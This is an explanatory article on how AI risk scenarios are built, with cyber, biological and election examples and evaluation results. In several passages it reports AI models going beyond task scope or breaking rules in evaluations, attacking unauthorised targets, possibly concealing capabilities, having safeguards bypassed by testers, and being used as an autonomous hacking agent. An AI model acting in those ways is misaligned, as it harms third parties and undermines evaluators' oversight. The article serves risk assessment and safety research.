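# The parts of an AI risk scenario: hazard, actors, incentives, resources, controls and those harmed

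## What is an AI risk scenario, and what are its six parts?

An AI risk scenario is an account of how a source of danger, such as a model with dangerous capabilities, could cause a particular harm. The analyst identifies who might exploit the danger, what they would have to do, which defences they would face, and who would be harmed and what they would lose. Developers and regulators can use scenarios to decide which precautions a model needs and, where the evidence allows, to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

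The practice is older than modern AI. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, broke the catastrophic failure of a nuclear reactor into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats that study as an example for current work on AI to follow, but cautions that engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a reactor fails, while nobody can do the same for a general-purpose model working in open-ended surroundings. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act nevertheless calls on developers of the most advanced models to model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. The Code does not define these methods, and Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on what they are.

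Malcolm Murray, who works on risk modelling at the research organisation SaferAI, sets out what a risk model has to contain in two passages of his essay "The Shifting Nature of AI Risk" (2024, judging by its contents). In the first, he observes that testing an AI model's capabilities covers only one part of a risk assessment. The capability is the hazard, and an assessor also has to consider the actors who might exploit it, their incentives and their resources. In the second, he adds the controls that stand in the way and the recipients of the harm (people, economic assets and democratic institutions). The count of six comes from combining the two passages, and other authors divide the subject differently.

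His complaint about capability testing has since become common. Most large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which commit them to certain precautions once a model reaches a stated level of ability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that the thresholds in these frameworks measure abilities rather than risk. Two models with the same test score can pose very different risks if one is open to anyone and the other only to vetted laboratories. Thresholds can also understate risk, since an ability that looks tolerable alone may become dangerous in combination with another.

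### Hazard, harm and risk

These words need to be defined before the parts can be used, and the field has a poor record of defining its terms. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalls that the newly founded Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk". After four years the committee gave up and recommended that each author define the word in his own way and explain it clearly. Risk managers still have several definitions to choose from. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, quote one standard that defines risk as the possibility of an undesired event and another that defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can include good surprises as well as bad ones.

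Writers on AI safety mostly follow the engineering usage. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is written for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures. The guide's "probability" includes exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage, so it covers most of what Murray lists separately.

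The older and more useful definition for present purposes comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. To ask what the risk is, on their account, is to ask three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

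R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N.

In an example Kaplan gave later, the event is a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01 per cent, and the consequences are $100,000 of damage, two injuries, some environmental harm and embarrassment for the company. Each *s* stands for a class of events. "Pipe break" covers breaks of every size, and "a gang extorts a small firm" covers many gangs and firms. Because no list of classes is complete, Kaplan and Garrick add one more for everything the analyst has not thought of, and ask what probability to assign it.

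In a footnote they define a hazard as the same set without the probabilities, which expresses Murray's point rather exactly. A capability test can help establish what might happen and perhaps how bad it would be, but most of the probability term, *p*, remains unknown until someone has examined the actors and defences. Their example is the ocean, which is a hazard to everyone. A person crossing it in a rowboat runs a great risk, while a passenger on the liner Queen Elizabeth runs a small one because the ship is a safeguard. They write this as risk = hazard ÷ safeguards. The equation is an illustration and hardly usable for calculation, but it does imply that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes, though never zero.

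### What makes a scenario well formed

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) supplies the order that Murray's list lacks. It defines a risk scenario as a logically ordered chain of events from a single hazard to a concrete harm. A well-formed scenario includes the initiating hazard, the preconditions, the intermediate events in causal order (both human actions and the states of technical systems), the barriers that may hold or fail, and the final harm.

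In one scenario, a criminal group uses a model to help extort a small firm. The hazard is the model's skill at writing persuasive messages and working code. The preconditions include a group that has access to the model and expects to get paid, and a firm that cannot trade without its computers. In the events that follow, an employee trusts a false message, and the group enters the firm's network, locks its files and demands money. A mail filter, a suspicious colleague or a sound backup might interrupt this sequence at different points. If they all fail, the firm loses some days of business and possibly pays a ransom.

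Actors, incentives and resources appear here only as preconditions, and they are easy to leave out. Touzet and colleagues, for example, sketch a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises a democratic election. The causes are convincing synthetic media, human overseers who fail to detect the fakes, targeted delivery to persuadable voters, and amplification by a platform's recommendation algorithms. The tree doesn't include who runs the campaign, what they want from it or who pays for it. The sketch is only a table entry meant to illustrate a technique, but an estimate based on it would not change if a sponsor lost interest. It also joins the causes by "and" and "or" without grouping them, so on one reading targeted delivery alone would be enough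 to destabilise the election, even without synthetic media.

### Threat models and safety cases

Touzet and colleagues use "threat modelling" to mean the branch of risk modelling in which the path to harm usually includes an adversary who intends it. They acknowledge that some sources, including the US standards agency NIST, also apply the term to unintended threats. Under the narrower meaning, an AI agent that wipes a hospital's records because it misread an instruction belongs in a risk scenario but not in a threat model. Koessler and Schuett repeat a common division of AI risks into misuse, where someone intends harm; accidents, where no one does; and structural risks, which arise from wider forces such as competition that leads companies to cut corners on safety. Murray's parts fit misuse best because they include incentives, which presuppose someone who stands to gain.

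Unlike a scenario, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The writer starts with that conclusion, divides it into smaller claims, gathers evidence for each, and identifies "defeaters", the conditions under which the argument would fail. A scenario writer starts with a hazard and asks what would happen next. Murray and colleagues describe their own approach as following a chronological or causal logic, whereas a safety case follows an argumentative one.

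Touzet and colleagues stress this difference. They argue that someone writing a safety case looks for the smallest body of evidence that will credibly support the claim, and doesn't need to explore every path to harm. The writer may also replace an untestable claim with a related one that can be tested, which helps the argument but makes it less clear how things go wrong. They also cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's concern that people who set out to prove a system safe will tend to find evidence that it is.

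These criticisms are reasonable, but they come from people who build risk models for a living, and one is weaker than it seems. Murray and colleagues write that their method aims to map all possible scenarios, whereas a safety case covers only those that bear on its argument. Yet when they sort cyber attacks by actor, target and type of attack, they get 560 combinations, then use historical records, plausibility and the likely effect of AI to pick a small number for modelling. That is sensible, but it means that a set of scenarios has gaps too. The two methods still differ in direction. Jackson and colleagues treat them as complements, using the probabilities and severities from a risk model as evidence in a safety case.

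### Three scenarios, part by part

The table below gives illustrative entries for the six parts in three cases of misuse. Each column is a class of scenarios in Kaplan and Garrick's sense.

| Part | A criminal group extorts a small firm | A small group seeks a biological weapon | A covert campaign tries to influence an election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A model that can write persuasive messages and working code | A model that can give expert help with laboratory problems | A model that can produce tailored and believable political content in bulk |
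| Actors | Profit-seeking gangs | A handful of people who want mass casualties | A foreign state, or a contractor working for a party |
| Incentives | The expected ransom, set against the chance of arrest | Ideology or revenge, set against the danger to themselves and the chance of discovery | A friendlier government, set against the cost of exposure |
| Resources | Some technical skill, rented tools, time | Laboratory skill, materials, equipment, money, secrecy | Staff, accounts, knowledge of local politics, a budget |
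| Controls | Refusals by the model, mail filters, backups, police | Refusals by the model, checks by suppliers, intelligence work, public health measures | Refusals by the model, detection by platforms, journalists, election authorities |
| Harm recipients | The firm, its staff and its customers | The people infected, health services, the wider economy | Voters, candidates, trust in the result |

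Only some of these parts translate directly into numbers. Murray and colleagues build a misuse model from four quantities: how many actors carry out this type of attack, how often each tries per year, how likely each required step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. Incentives have no number of their own but affect the first two quantities, because a better prospect of gain draws in more actors. Resources and controls affect the chance of success at each step, which depends on what the attacker has and what stands in the way. They can affect other quantities too, since a gang with more time tries more often, and a good backup reduces the damage more than the chance of a break-in. The amount of damage also depends on who is harmed. The hazard isn't tied to any one quantity, so an assessor looks for its effect in all four.

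The extortion column is the easiest to fill with figures. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a calculation of the harm from ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until someone pays. It assumes ten groups that each make 200 attacks a year, a 0.064 probability that an attack succeeds, and $0.8 million of damage per success. That makes 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of harm a year. The assumed ransom is $165,000 per successful attack, roughly a fifth of the damage. The ransom belongs under incentives and the damage under harm, because measuring harm by what criminals earn would miss most of it.

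Gangs attack firms every week, so a yearly rate is meaningful. In the biological case, there are almost no attacks to count. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk, which is useful but does not give a rate. Kaplan distinguishes the two situations. Where events repeat, likelihood is a frequency that someone could in principle measure. For a single undertaking, it is the degree of confidence that the evidence supports, so two analysts who report "one per cent" in these different senses mean different things.

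The biological column also shows why Kaplan and Garrick preferred to describe risk as probability *and* consequence rather than probability *times* consequence. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a million deaths and the certainty of a hundred deaths both give a product of a hundred deaths. A government would treat them as different problems, but it couldn't tell from the product alone which one it faced.

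For the election, the amount of harm is hard to measure. An investigator could count false accounts or the people who saw a fabricated video, or even estimate how many votes moved. None of these quite measures the loss Murray has in mind when he lists democratic institutions among the recipients of harm. Guide 51's definition of harm covers people, property and the environment, but does not include institutions. Kaplan and Garrick allow for several kinds of damage side by side, with deaths on one axis and property on another, so their definition could take a further axis for public trust, though somebody would still have to choose the units. Murray and colleagues count cyber damage in dollars. They intend their method for harmful manipulation as well, but have tested it mostly on cyber attacks.

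## When is a model's capability a hazard, and how is it measured?

In each of those three scenarios, the hazard is something a model can do well. Most such abilities also have good uses, and Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classes them as hazards because they are dual-use. A model with expert knowledge of biology, for example, can help both medical researchers and someone who wants a weapon. On this view, an ability is a hazard if a plausible chain of events leads from it to harm, even if that chain has not begun. Chin admits that the line between a hazard and other sources of risk is partly subjective. He also allows for hazards of incompetence, where a model fails at something people rely on it to do.

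None of this settles how large the risk is. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a formula for likelihood, which Murray and colleagues quote:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse).

The vertical bar means "given that". A capability test mainly helps estimate the first term. Suppose the test is conclusive and this term is 1. If the chance of misuse is one in a hundred and the chance that misuse ends in harm is one in ten, the scenario has a likelihood of one in a thousand. If both chances are one in two, the likelihood is one in four. In these invented examples, two situations with the same test score differ 250-fold in likelihood. The product does not include severity. A stronger capability may also raise the other two terms.

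### Capability, propensity and affordance

A capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to perform. A propensity is what it tends to do, and an affordance is something the deployed system can use, such as a tool, a permission or an internet connection. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) uses these categories in an appendix on systemic risk.

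The appendix distinguishes types of risk from their sources, meaning what might give rise to them. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the types include risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society. Developers must always assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The sources include capabilities and propensities. BCLP, a law firm, cites offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight as examples of the listed capabilities, and misalignment with human intent, unreliability, "lawlessness" and discriminatory bias as examples of the propensities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must also look at affordances. The distinction between capabilities and propensities matters most for evading oversight, since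 a model might be able to do it but never try, or might try often but do it badly.

A model's hazard can change while its capability stays the same, as happened with Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can download and run, by 27 July. British and American government evaluators tested the model between those dates, and Moonshot later published the weights, as TechInformed reports. Before publication the company controlled access, so it could in principle watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains that open release ends these options permanently, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines where nobody monitors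 them. Publishing Kimi K3's weights removed less protection than it might have, because the model's safeguards had not stopped the evaluators from attempting cyber attacks before publication.

Tools change the hazard in a similar way. Without them, a model can only tell a person what to try. When the evaluators gave Kimi K3 access to a simulated network, it could carry out the attack there itself.

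Propensity must be tested separately from capability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* looked for cases in which a model went outside the scope of a cyber task or broke its rules to reach the goal. Every model tested attempted this some of the time, and more capable models did not do so more often. AISI concludes that training methods substantially shape the behaviour.

Results can also depend on the situation the tester sets up, and a single score for how well a model behaves would hide such differences. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level* reports an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after decoy targets in 56 per cent of tasks, while the newer and more capable GPT-6 Astra kept to its assignment. But in a simulation that AISI described in September 2026, Astra carried out unauthorised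 attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### What questions and practical tasks can show

The easiest way to test a model's capability is to ask it questions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. To infer from good written answers that a model would help someone do harm, one has to assume that the person could recognise a good answer, obtain the materials and do the practical work, so researchers also run trials with novices. Benchmark scores are also imperfect proxies because, as Murray and colleagues point out, one score may reflect several abilities at once.

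Practical tasks remove some of this guesswork, because the model has to produce something that works. In a "capture the flag" exercise, it must break into a small test system and retrieve a hidden string of text. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level exercises before April 2025, and that a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them. But each exercise tests a particular skill in isolation, and an attacker needs many skills in succession. If an attack had 32 steps and a model had an independent 96 per cent chance of succeeding at each, it would complete the attack only about 27 per cent of the time (0.96³² ≈ 0.27). Real attackers can retry a step or try another route, so this calculation only roughly illustrates how a model can score highly on separate tasks and still often fail to complete an attack.

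Some tasks use real software. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, sets 41 tasks based on known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards exploiting each one. The model is given the flaw at the start, so a high score doesn't show that it could have found the flaw itself. FrontierCyber, from the security firm Irregular, uses real systems and configurations. Irregular says that even there, a changed setting or one extra application can open or close a path of attack. Generalising from the results therefore means assuming that real targets resemble the tested ones in the details that affect whether an attack works.

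### The 32-step simulated attack

AISI built a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, to test whether models can link the steps of an attack together. The range, called "The Last Ones", represents a corporate network with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. A full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with initial access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

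AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, records the first full completion. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 followed with two completions. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The latest counts are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published jointly with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in July. AISI's list of later posts includes no newer counts.

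| Model | Reported | Full completions | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 steps |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 2 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5, later count | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 steps |
| Two most reliable publicly released closed models, unnamed | July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | – |

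By July, four publicly released closed-weight models had completed the range, and the most cyber-capable American models reached 28.5 steps on average. But ten attempts is a small sample. Assuming independent trials, the usual 95 per cent interval for the true success rate is about 7 to 65 per cent for three successes in ten, and 26 to 88 per cent for six in ten. By itself, the rise from three completions to six could therefore be due to chance. The newer Mythos Preview also succeeded on a second range that the earlier version had failed, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

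When a model completes the range, AISI concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks by itself, if someone directs it to and has already got it inside. The designers deliberately built an attack path into the range, which has no defenders, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. In the extortion scenario, the test provides evidence about the steps after the employee has trusted the false message and before anyone demands money, assuming the firm's defences are about as poor as those in the simulation.

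Failures are also hard to interpret. The second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI could not say whether the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version finished the range in three of ten attempts. An AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models and found that performance rose log-linearly with computing effort, with no plateau, so multiplying the computing budget by a given factor added roughly the same amount of progress each time. A finding that a model cannot complete an attack therefore applies only to the budget tested.

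Test conditions may also differ from those of public use. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. In another exercise, with 122 runs on two ranges, AISI also gave the models open internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it. This is the right way to measure a capability, but an analyst estimating the risk from the public version has to account for its safeguards.

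### Red-teaming, and errors in both directions

In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to make a model or its safeguards fail. A successful attack shows that a failure is possible. AISI's testers, for example, easily got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. If testers find no failures, how much that shows depends on whether they were as skilled, patient and well funded as later attackers. Refusal rates have the same weakness, because they cover only the attacks that the testers chose. The National CIO Review reports that in OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

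Testers also tend to look for hazards where they expect to find them. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise this selective testing and suggest working systematically through a system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and affordances to find hazards nobody had listed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies, and most got close to zero for commitments to look for unknown risks.

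Tests can overstate or understate a model's capability. A model that finds the answer online or breaks into the scoring software may seem to have a skill it lacks. AISI reads transcripts by hand to catch this and believes that no successful cheating has entered its published results, though it acknowledges limits to that assurance. A small budget or poor tools will make a model seem less capable than it is, and Stelling and colleagues mention that a model might deliberately conceal a dangerous ability.

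### When a benchmark runs out

A test stops being useful for comparison once the best models get nearly everything right. AISI ran into this problem with its shorter cyber tasks. It uses them to estimate a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model completes with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 80 per cent reliability was 16 minutes. AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend by so much that the method began to fail. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

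These results came from tests with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the cap, AISI says, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate a horizon. The cap keeps models comparable but understates what they can do, so the results are reasonable for measuring a trend but poor for judging a hazard. A near-perfect score supports only a lower bound on what a model can do.

Saturation can also make unequal models look alike. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on several benchmarks used to compare them, so the results did not show a large difference in their ability to develop exploits. Replacement benchmarks also saturate quickly. In July 2026 the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder. By September, Astra had scored 100 per cent, according to Android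 Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. It scored 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, a harder benchmark, which leaves room to distinguish it from later models.

### What OpenAI's "Critical" designation of Astra asserts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the "High" level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

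On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still unreleased. This meant that the tests so far had not shown that Astra fell short of the level, which is different from showing that Astra reached it. A company with weaker tests will be unable to rule out the level for more models. Analysts will overstate the hazard if they treat the announcement as proof of the capability, but they may act too late if they wait for proof.

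There is a good argument for acting on a "cannot rule out" finding. If precautions cost *C* and would avert a loss *L*, they are worth taking when the probability *p* that they are needed exceeds *C*/*L*. For a loss a thousand times the cost, a probability just above one in a thousand is enough. But the finding doesn't give a value for *p*, only a judgement that it is too high to ignore. OpenAI acted without such an estimate, citing the preliminary evidence and a separate security incident in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) as reasons to strengthen its monitoring and containment.

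The positive finding followed on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) asserted that the model meets the threshold. This means that "with the right tools and access", Astra can discover unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing it at every stage. Completing AISI's undefended range would not be enough to support this claim. Some outside evidence points the same way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which came out of work with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large gain, though Astra still failed more than 60 per cent of the challenges.

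The designation describes what Astra could do with certain tools and access. It does not identify who would use the model for an attack, how many such people there are, what they would want, how much harm would result, or how likely that harm is in any period. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) understandably confused capability with risk when it described OpenAI as having determined that Astra represents a "critical" cybersecurity risk. The version most people can use is also a different hazard from the one behind the designation. Android Central reports that OpenAI restricted that version to defensive work at launch and blocked the creation of exploits.

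### The case for thresholds and the case against

Tying precautions to capabilities is practical for developers because they can test a model before anyone outside has used it. If they waited for enough attacks to estimate a rate, the harm would already have happened. Stelling and colleagues quote the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that regards preparing for risks that have not yet emerged as a challenge unique to this field. Stelling and colleagues largely accept the argument. They write that aviation and nuclear power learned from accidents over decades, whereas some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, and capabilities may arrive before safeguards.

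SaferAI objects that a capability threshold doesn't state how much risk is tolerable. Murray and colleagues contrast it with an American aviation rule, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. None of the twelve company frameworks is nearly that specific. All of them scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimized" seems open to the same objection. But its framework commits the company to evaluating the likelihood of severe harm in deployment, with threat models that take safeguards into account, so the analysis doesn't have to end with the capability.

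Developers and their critics disagree less than the criticism suggests. Stelling and colleagues propose that a company first state the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. From that it would derive pairs of thresholds, so that a model reaching a certain capability score must have safeguards of a certain strength. The company would still use capability tests, but it would have to justify the thresholds with a risk model. Developers can fairly reply that aviation regulators have records of many flights, while Murray and colleagues themselves concede that there is little data on harm from AI. A numerical tolerance set today would therefore rest heavily on expert judgement.

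Thresholds work worst when the risk changes but the model's capability stays the same. A company whose model crosses a threshold can guard that model, but other developers will reach the same threshold later and may publish their weights. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models it had tested trailed the closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

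## Which people and groups could turn the hazard into harm?

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can use its capabilities, but some people can do far more harm with them than others. A hobbyist who obtains working attack code still has to choose a target, get past its defences and turn the break-in into money or damage. A state intelligence service already employs people who do all this, so the same code might save it only a few days of work. An analyst cannot sensibly estimate the chance of success or the damage without specifying which of them is attacking.

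### RAND's five levels of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines how AI companies could stop thieves from copying their models. After consulting security experts, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, sorted attackers into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same levels to study the theft of research ideas. The figures below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

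| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target | Hobbyists, or experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals, or capable groups on low-priority attacks |
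| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access (insiders have the reverse) | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100, with varied professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support, such as legal cover | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
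| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states value most |

RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum and admits that they combine funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and prior access into one dimension. The insider fits this dimension badly. A senior researcher with a grudge may have no budget but already has the access that a criminal gang would spend months trying to get. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that both belong in OC3 because robust protection against either takes a comparable investment. That grouping makes sense for a company planning its security, but an analyst writing a scenario should separate them because the insider can skip the early steps of the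 attack.

The attacker's level also matters more for some routes of attack than for others. RAND's experts judged eight of 38 routes probably infeasible for attackers below OC4. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords or badly configured systems, because these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

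### From operations to actors

RAND's scale classifies operations, so the same organisation can appear at several levels. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A skilled gang that sends the same crude attack to thousands of strangers is carrying out an OC1 operation. SaferAI needs types of actor for its risk models, so *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* labels each actor by the highest level of operation it would carry out, such as "OC3 actor".

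This makes actors easier to count, but an analyst can easily overstate what they usually do. The earlier ransomware calculation assumes that each group makes 200 attacks a year, or more than one every two days. Ten people cannot spend several months on each one. An OC3 actor working at that pace would carry out most of its attacks well below its limit, so the estimated chance of success should reflect the effort it actually makes.

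AI also makes the labels harder to assign. If one person with a model can do the work of ten professionals, an analyst could move that person up the scale, or keep the label and raise the chance of success. Either is defensible, but doing both would count AI's help twice. SaferAI's models keep the type of actor fixed and estimate how AI changes that actor's results. However, SaferAI chooses scenarios using a plausibility check that rules out hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. If AI made such attacks feasible, this check could exclude the change the models are meant to detect. Murray and colleagues partly guard against this by also looking for attacks that were impossible before AI, but they can only include attacks that someone has thought of.

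### What a biological scale would need

The levels would need new criteria to work for biological attacks. These would have to cover laboratory skill, access to a laboratory and materials, the ability to work undetected for a long time, and whether the actor has a legitimate job that explains the work. Budget and staff would be poor guides, because a trained scientist with a laboratory might be more capable than a richer group without one.

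Each of RAND's categories includes all the capacities of those below it, but a larger group can be worse at keeping a plot secret because it has more members who might talk. If each member independently had a 5 per cent chance of exposing the plot, the risk of exposure would be about 10 per cent for a pair and about 64 per cent for a group of 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰). The 5 per cent figure is invented, but the example suggests that a scale for biological threats should rate actors' skill, access and secrecy separately instead of giving each actor a single rank.

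### How analysts count actors

A scenario also needs to state how many actors there are, because a small chance of success can add up over many attempts. If an attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working and people make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

Analysts usually begin with known groups. To estimate risk without AI, SaferAI draws on law enforcement, government security agencies, security companies and the specialist press. Starting with known groups is reasonable for extortion by established gangs, but less useful if AI brings in people who have never attacked anyone. To account for those people, the analyst has to start with who can get access to the model. For a restricted model, this might be a short list of approved customers plus anyone able to steal access, while for an open-weight model such as Kimi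 K3, it is almost anyone with suitable hardware.

Most of these people could not use the model to cause serious harm, and some of those who could would have managed without it. The rest could succeed only with AI. Murray and colleagues cite work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead that considers what would follow if AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. If there were a million such students, 100,000 would gain the ability. If one in a million of those 100,000 would attempt an attack, the expected number of new attackers is 0.1; if one in 100,000 would, it is 1. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the tiny fraction who would attempt an attack, which nobody has measured. The calculation also assumes that people who want to attack are as likely as other students to gain the ability.

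Groups that could already attack without AI need separate treatment, because AI may let each of them attack more often even if it doesn't add to their number.

### Why the counts are so uncertain

When SaferAI asked nine cyber security experts to estimate AI's effects, their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of actors, than for probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a count has no such limit, and partly because the counts are based on poor records.

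A count of detected attacks will miss more of those by highly capable attackers than by less capable ones, because the most capable are best at hiding. According to RAND, most advanced intruders remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Failed attempts are also easy to miss, because a firm that deletes a suspicious message may never report it.

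Statisticians sometimes estimate the size of a hidden population from the overlap between two lists. If one company identified 60 attacker groups, another identified 50, and ten appeared on both lists, the standard estimate would be 60 × 50 ÷ 10 = 300 groups. The method works only if being detected by one company doesn't change a group's chance of being detected by the other. AI companies share intelligence about attackers, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high, because groups that use only one company's models reduce the overlap.

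Analysts may not even be sure what to count. Anthropic's investigators concluded that several groups of criminals belonged to the same extortion operation, although the groups seemed to work separately and each had its own tools. Influence campaigns raise a similar difficulty because one advertising agency may work for several political clients. An analyst should count the clients to estimate how often campaigns begin, but the agencies to estimate how many could run at once.

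### GTG-1002

Reports of actual misuse offer some check on these estimates. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known case. The company detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The well-resourced, professionally coordinated group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

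*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later analysis for Anthropic, describes how the group connected Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to openly available security-testing tools. The agent then carried out many stages of the attack itself, deciding what to do next as it went.

This account calls for some caution because Anthropic supplied the model, investigated the misuse and wrote the report, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind its attribution to China. The case also provides no comparison with what the group could have done without AI. A professional group with state backing might have broken into a handful of the 30 organisations anyway, perhaps more slowly or with more staff.

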